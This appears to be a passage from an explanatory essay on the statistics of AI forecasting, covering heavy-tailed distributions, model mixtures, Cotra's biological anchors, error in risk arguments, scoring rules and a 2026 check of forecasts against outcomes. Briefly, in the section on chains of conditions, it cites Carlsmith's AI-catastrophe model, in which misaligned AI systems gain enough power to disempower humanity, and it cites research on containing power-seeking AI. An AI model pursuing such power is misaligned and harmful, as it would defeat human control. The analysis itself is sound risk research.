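The best policy for a government that must choose before it knows the true inputs may differ from that average. In Jones's formula, the expected benefit of spending depends on the initial extinction risk, δ₀, only through its mean, if the risk is independent of the other inputs. The shape of a forecaster's distribution for δ₀ therefore doesn't affect the decision unless it changes the mean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that δ₀ is 10% and a 90% chance that it is zero. The mean is 1%, so the government should spend 15.8% of GDP, as in the baseline. Averaging the best policies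 for the two cases, 39% and zero, would give only about 4%.

The model also has no tail of smaller disasters. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. The capped power law at the start of this section would need about 210 incidents to produce the same number with α = 0.7, or nearly 28,000 with α = 1.5. Including such incidents would strengthen Jones's case, and they could make up the whole case for someone who puts extinction risk near zero.

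### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

In an expected-loss calculation, a tiny probability can determine the decision if the stakes are large enough. Suppose someone claims that a project has a 1 in 10^15 chance of saving 10^20 future lives. The expected gain is 100,000 lives, and the person could double it without new evidence by claiming twice as many future lives. Critics object that a sensible decision should not depend on such claims.

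A simple remedy is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. Weitzman considers such cut-offs arbitrary and rejects treating a small, imprecise probability as exactly zero. A threshold also gives different answers depending on how people divide up a risk. If a 1% risk consists of 10,000 separate one-in-a-million risks, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 applied to each one would discard the entire risk.

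The strongest reply is that the case for reducing AI risk does not depend on tiny probabilities. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They reject the argument from vast future populations as a basis for democratic policy, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. In Jones's formula, for example, making survival 1,000 times as valuable would raise optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 77%.

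Counting only people alive today limits the stakes, so a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction amounts to less than one expected death. A 1% chance is far too large to call tiny, and Jones notes that the median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey put existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Critics can still dispute those probabilities or doubt that spending would reduce the risk, but these are disagreements about AI and safety research that a general rule for ignoring small probabilities would not resolve.

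## How should a forecast combine several possible tails?

A forecaster who cannot choose between several distributions can keep them all, give each a weight and average their probabilities. The result is a mixture. Its chance of a wait longer than t is

S(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + … + wₙSₙ(t)

where the weights add up to 1. In Bayesian model averaging, the weights come from Bayes' rule. Each one starts as the forecaster's initial belief in a model, which the forecaster then multiplies by the probability that the model gave to the data:

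wᵢ ∝ (initial weight of model i) × Pr(data | model i)

The expert survey team averaged respondents' curves in a similar way, with equal weights, and the AI Futures Project has weighed several forecasting methods. Averaging means the forecast doesn't rely on a single family of distributions. The far tail still depends on judgment, because data from the middle of the distribution set the weights, while the component with the heaviest tail supplies most of the probability there.

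### A small weight on a heavy tail

A forecaster might give a weight of 90% to the lognormal curve from the earlier example and 10% to the log-logistic. Both curves have a median of 10 years and a 90th percentile of 30.

| Wait longer than | Chance under the mixture | Share of that chance from the log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 10% | 10% |
| 100 years | 0.42% | 23% |
| 316 years | 0.013% | 80% |
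| 1,000 years | 0.001% | 99.7% |

For very long waits, the mixture is close to 0.1 × (10/t)², a power law with α = 2. Cutting the log-logistic's weight to 1% would divide this far tail by ten and leave α unchanged. If any component has an infinite mean, so does the mixture, however small that component's weight. For example, giving 1% weight to the unknown-hazard curve with k = 1 would make the mixture's mean infinite.

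Data do little to settle these weights. Suppose the lognormal is correct, and a forecaster starts with equal weights on it and the log-logistic, then updates them using records of comparable waits. Raising the lognormal's weight to 90% takes about 225 recorded waits on average. The two densities are so similar where most waits fall that a typical record changes the odds by only about 1%. A wait of more than 316 years would shift the odds towards the log-logistic by a factor of 36, but even under the log-logistic only one wait in a thousand is that long.

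An AI milestone has no such records. We can directly observe only that it has not arrived yet, so Bayes' rule multiplies each curve's weight by that curve's S(t). Both curves put S(t) at 50% after ten years and 10% after thirty, so the weights are still exactly 90% and 10% at both dates. After a century without the milestone, the log-logistic's weight would have risen from 10% to 23%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

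The best-known mixture in AI forecasting combines guesses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the algorithms of 2020. A transformative model is one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) compared the training run with several biological quantities and gave each comparison a weight. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI and are in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

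| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
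| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution hypothesis implies | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Under the mixture, the probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

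The last row of the table, where none of the hypotheses holds, has a large effect on the late tail. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case, so its 10% weight accounts for 10 of the 22 percentage points after 2100. She thought a weight of 25% would also be defensible. Scaling the other weights down to make room for it would raise the chance of a date after 2100 from 22% to 35%, but would lower the chance before 2030 only from 8% to about 7%.

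Cotra had some evidence about the early tail. By 2020, developers had already trained a model with about 10^23 FLOP, and it had not transformed the economy. She therefore gave requirements below that level no probability and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27 FLOP, because she thought a company would probably have spent the money already if so little compute were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's.

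The largest error in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast was its rate of algorithmic progress, though critics spent much of their effort on the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the model's dates.

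A simple calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much more. Going from 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold growth. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only 1.8 years at the slower rate. (Cotra's own dates are later than this calculation implies, because she expected growth in spending and chip performance to slow.)

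Her figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that their efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative task, and she noted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency in the main stage of training language models has recently improved several-fold per year.

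Cotra's forecast used single values for the key growth rates, although it looked cautious because it spread its weights over thirteen orders of magnitude of computation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is quoted in Astral Codex Ten as criticising this choice and considering the model overconfident as a result. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026. Putting a 20% weight on 10.7-fold growth would have added a substantial chance of arrival in the early 2030s without changing the anchors.

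The blog Cold Takes drew a conclusion from the report that depends on fewer of its estimates. If models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates Cotra assumed, even the requirements near the top of her range will probably become affordable this century. Faster growth only strengthens this conclusion. Because it holds under nearly every component, it depends much less on the weights than a median date does.

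### Uncertainty along a chain of conditions

Forecasters often estimate AI risk by multiplying probabilities. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six conditions that must all hold for an AI catastrophe to happen before 2070. They include that companies have strong incentives to build powerful agents, that aligning these agents with human goals is hard, and that misaligned systems gain enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying his probabilities for the six conditions gave about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

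An entry in a 2022 essay contest replaced the single estimates in a version of this chain with distributions. The analyst asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, for the probability of each condition. Each of 5,000 simulations drew one person's answer at random for every condition and multiplied the six answers. Without the uncertainty, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and above 50% in about 5% of them. The analyst concluded that people had overestimated AI risk and gave 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, as the best estimate.

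When a forecast multiplies several uncertain probabilities, the median risk is normally far below the mean. Suppose that each of six conditions independently has a probability of 0.9 with 80% confidence and 0.1 with 20% confidence. The mean probability for each condition is 0.74, so the mean risk is 0.74⁶, or about 16%.

| Conditions with the low probability | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the average |
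|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 53% | 13.9 points |
| One | 39% | 5.9% | 2.3 points |
| Two or more | 34% | at most 0.7% | 0.2 points |

The median risk is 5.9%. A single low value divides the product by nine, and no high value elsewhere can offset it because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each added condition is another chance for a low value, so the gap between the median and the mean grows with the number of conditions.

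The method comes from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's 2018 paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, about why we see no sign of other civilisations. In one example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and a civilisation arises at a star only if nine conditions hold. If each condition has a probability of exactly 0.1, the galaxy contains 100 civilisations on average and is almost certain to contain at least one. If each probability is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the galaxy has about a one in five chance of being empty, so finding no other civilisations would not be very surprising.

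The Fermi paradox concerns the chance that the number of civilisations is zero, which depends on the whole distribution, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is the average of the possible risks, each weighted by its probability. That average is 16% in the six-condition example, and someone deciding how much to pay to prevent the catastrophe should use it rather than 5.9%. Readers of the contest entry made this objection. The geometric mean of odds does not give one person's overall probability when that person is unsure how large a risk is, though it may be a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts.

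The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 10 would prevent it entirely. At the average risk of 16.4%, buying the precaution has an expected net benefit of 6.4. If research could first reveal which row of the table is true, a government would buy the precaution only in the top row, and the expected net benefit would rise to 11.3, making the research worth 4.9 units. The contest entry similarly recommends research to distinguish high-risk from low-risk worlds, particularly on whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to gain power.

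The simulations also assumed that the conditions were independent, and the analyst acknowledged that correlation would break the method. In the six-condition example, suppose the low values always occur together because the same fact determines all six. The average risk then rises to 43% and the median to 53%, so the median now exceeds the average. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) considers a model in which disaster occurs only if several layers of protection fail. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favour either outcome, the relationships between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears. Four independent layers that each fail half the time all fail in 6% of cases. If the first layer still fails half the time, but each later layer fails 80% of the time when the one before it has failed, all four fail in 26% of cases.

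### When the argument itself may be wrong

A chain of conditions can also leave out routes to catastrophe. Suppose the chain gives a risk of 1.6%, but there is a one-in-five chance that it omits something important, in which case the risk is 20%. The overall risk is then 5.3%. If the chain had given 16%, the same doubt would raise it only to 17%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out this effect for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report gives only Pr(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

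Pr(X) = Pr(X | A) · Pr(A) + Pr(X | not A) · Pr(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw contributes a one-in-a-million chance, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate. This is a mixture of two models in which almost all the probability of catastrophe comes from the less likely model.

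Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

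Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error overall. It did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. The collider had been running for five years before other researchers noticed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion.

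*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the argument behind this number has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the overall risk is that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10^−36, a number nobody could justify.

Giving a small weight to a second model can greatly change the estimated chance that AI arrives very early or very late. An inverse Gaussian curve gave a 0.02% chance of arrival within a year, while a Weibull with the same median and 90th percentile gave 5.4%. Combining them with a 5% weight on the Weibull gives about 0.3%, nearly fifteen times the inverse Gaussian's estimate. Suppose another model gives a 0.1% chance that AI arrives after 2060. If there is a 5% chance that this model is wrong, and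 the chance of arrival after 2060 would then be 40%, the overall chance is 2.1%.

Allowing for errors in an argument changes moderate probabilities proportionally much less than tiny ones. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an allowance that doubles a risk of 0.001% would raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities of AI catastrophe "very far from tiny". For estimates between 1% and 20%, a flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower. The possibility of error is therefore a reason to distrust very confident forecasts, including confident predictions of doom, but it gives little support for raising a 10% estimate.

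The most effective remedy for a possible flaw in an argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, arguing that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were false, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have lasted as long as they have. AI forecasters seldom have independent evidence. The AI Futures Project got similar dates from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons, but all three reflect the same few companies and models.

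### Reporting and scoring the tails

A forecaster can show readers which numbers come from evidence by reporting each quantile under several distribution families. In the ten-year example, the four families put the chance of arrival within a year between 0.02% and 5.4%, but they agree on the median because all four were set to match it. The median therefore reflects the forecaster's judgment, while the first-year figure comes mostly from the choice of family. Reporting several families takes little work, but it does not reveal a mistake that all the curves share. Fitting Cotra's forecast with four families, for example, would not have exposed the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress.

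Stress tests are better at finding that sort of mistake. The forecaster changes one input at a time, by as much as it could plausibly be wrong, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast and let readers change the inputs. But a stress test depends on the ranges chosen, and a range around 30% a year that stopped at 60% would still have missed 200%. One safeguard is to work out how far an input would have to move to halve the time until arrival, then look for evidence that rules out such a value.

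Others doubt that a single probability is useful. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether any estimate in the policy debate is well justified, and asks how a government could use a speculative risk to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing open models. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that rough, contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that a government cannot avoid relying on them because doing nothing is also a choice.

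*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) promotes ways to quantify uncertainty without asking experts for a probability. A simple alternative to a single number is a range. Some decisions are the same across the whole range. A five-year project keeps between 72% and 80% of its value under the lognormal, log-logistic and Weibull curves, which is precise enough for most plans. But an emergency measure that is worthwhile only if the chance of arrival within a year exceeds 2% would be justified only under the Weibull. The range shows that this decision depends on the choice of curve, but a planner still has to make the decision. A planner who always prepares for the worst distribution in the range in effect gives the most dangerous tail a weight of 100%.

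Forecasters could also test tails by scoring past predictions, if the scoring rule is sensitive enough to differences between small probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.4% chance, another gives it 0.004%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.992 and 0.9999, which are almost the same. Under the log loss, which Adamczewski used to fit survey answers, the scores are 5.5 and 10.1.

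Even the log loss needs many outcomes. If the true chance of an early arrival is 0.4%, about 55 independent forecasts of similar events are needed, on average, before the evidence favours a forecaster who says 0.4% over one who says 5.4% by ten to one. Scoring only the occasions on which something extreme happened would seem to save time, but it rewards people who always predict extremes. A safer method scores every forecast and gives more weight to a region of dates chosen in advance:

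score = ∫ v(t) · (F(t) − I(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast chance of arrival by time t, I(t) is 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 otherwise, and v(t) is the weight. A large v(t) in the first few years makes the score a test of the early tail. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe at every date. A single AI milestone yields only one score, so testing early tails properly requires many smaller predictions, such as predictions of benchmark results and revenue.

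### Thin early tails or late forecasts?

By October 2026, enough of those smaller predictions had reached their target dates for a partial test. Todd compared the outcomes with forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the public.

| Measure | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | below 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
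| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | below 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The revenue forecast is from superforecasters. The first two rows use Todd's forecasts as upper limits, because he had expected faster progress than most people. The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

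All five outcomes in the table beat the median forecast. If the medians were right and only the early tails were too thin, each outcome had about a 50% chance of doing this, so the chance of all five doing it was 1 in 32, assuming the outcomes were independent. If the forecasts were late enough that each outcome had an 80% chance of beating them, the chance of all five doing so was 33%. This favours late forecasts over thin tails by about ten to one. However, the outcomes are not really independent, since the same improvements in AI drove all of them. If they amount to two independent results, the ratio drops to about 2.6 to one.

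Todd's explanation also suggests that the error was in the centre of his forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old and new trends, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. Three of his five formal forecasts were on course to fall within his stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

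Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was nearly exact for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%). It was fairly close on two other benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Moving every AI forecast earlier by the same factor would therefore make some of them worse.

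A mixture of two trends has a practical advantage over a forecast halfway between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year on the old trend and 15 on the new one. A forecaster who expects 11.5 points, give or take 2, has ruled out both trends. One who gives the trends equal weight keeps both and can update quickly as results come in. If yearly progress typically varies by about 3 points around its trend, one year with a gain of 15 points raises the weight of the faster trend from 50% to 94%. The update is large because the two trends predict different results every year. A lognormal and a log-logistic make such similar predictions for ordinary cases that separating them takes hundreds of observations.

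Todd also says he put too little weight on further acceleration. A mixture of only those two trends would have done the same, because data cannot raise the weight of a model the forecaster left out.
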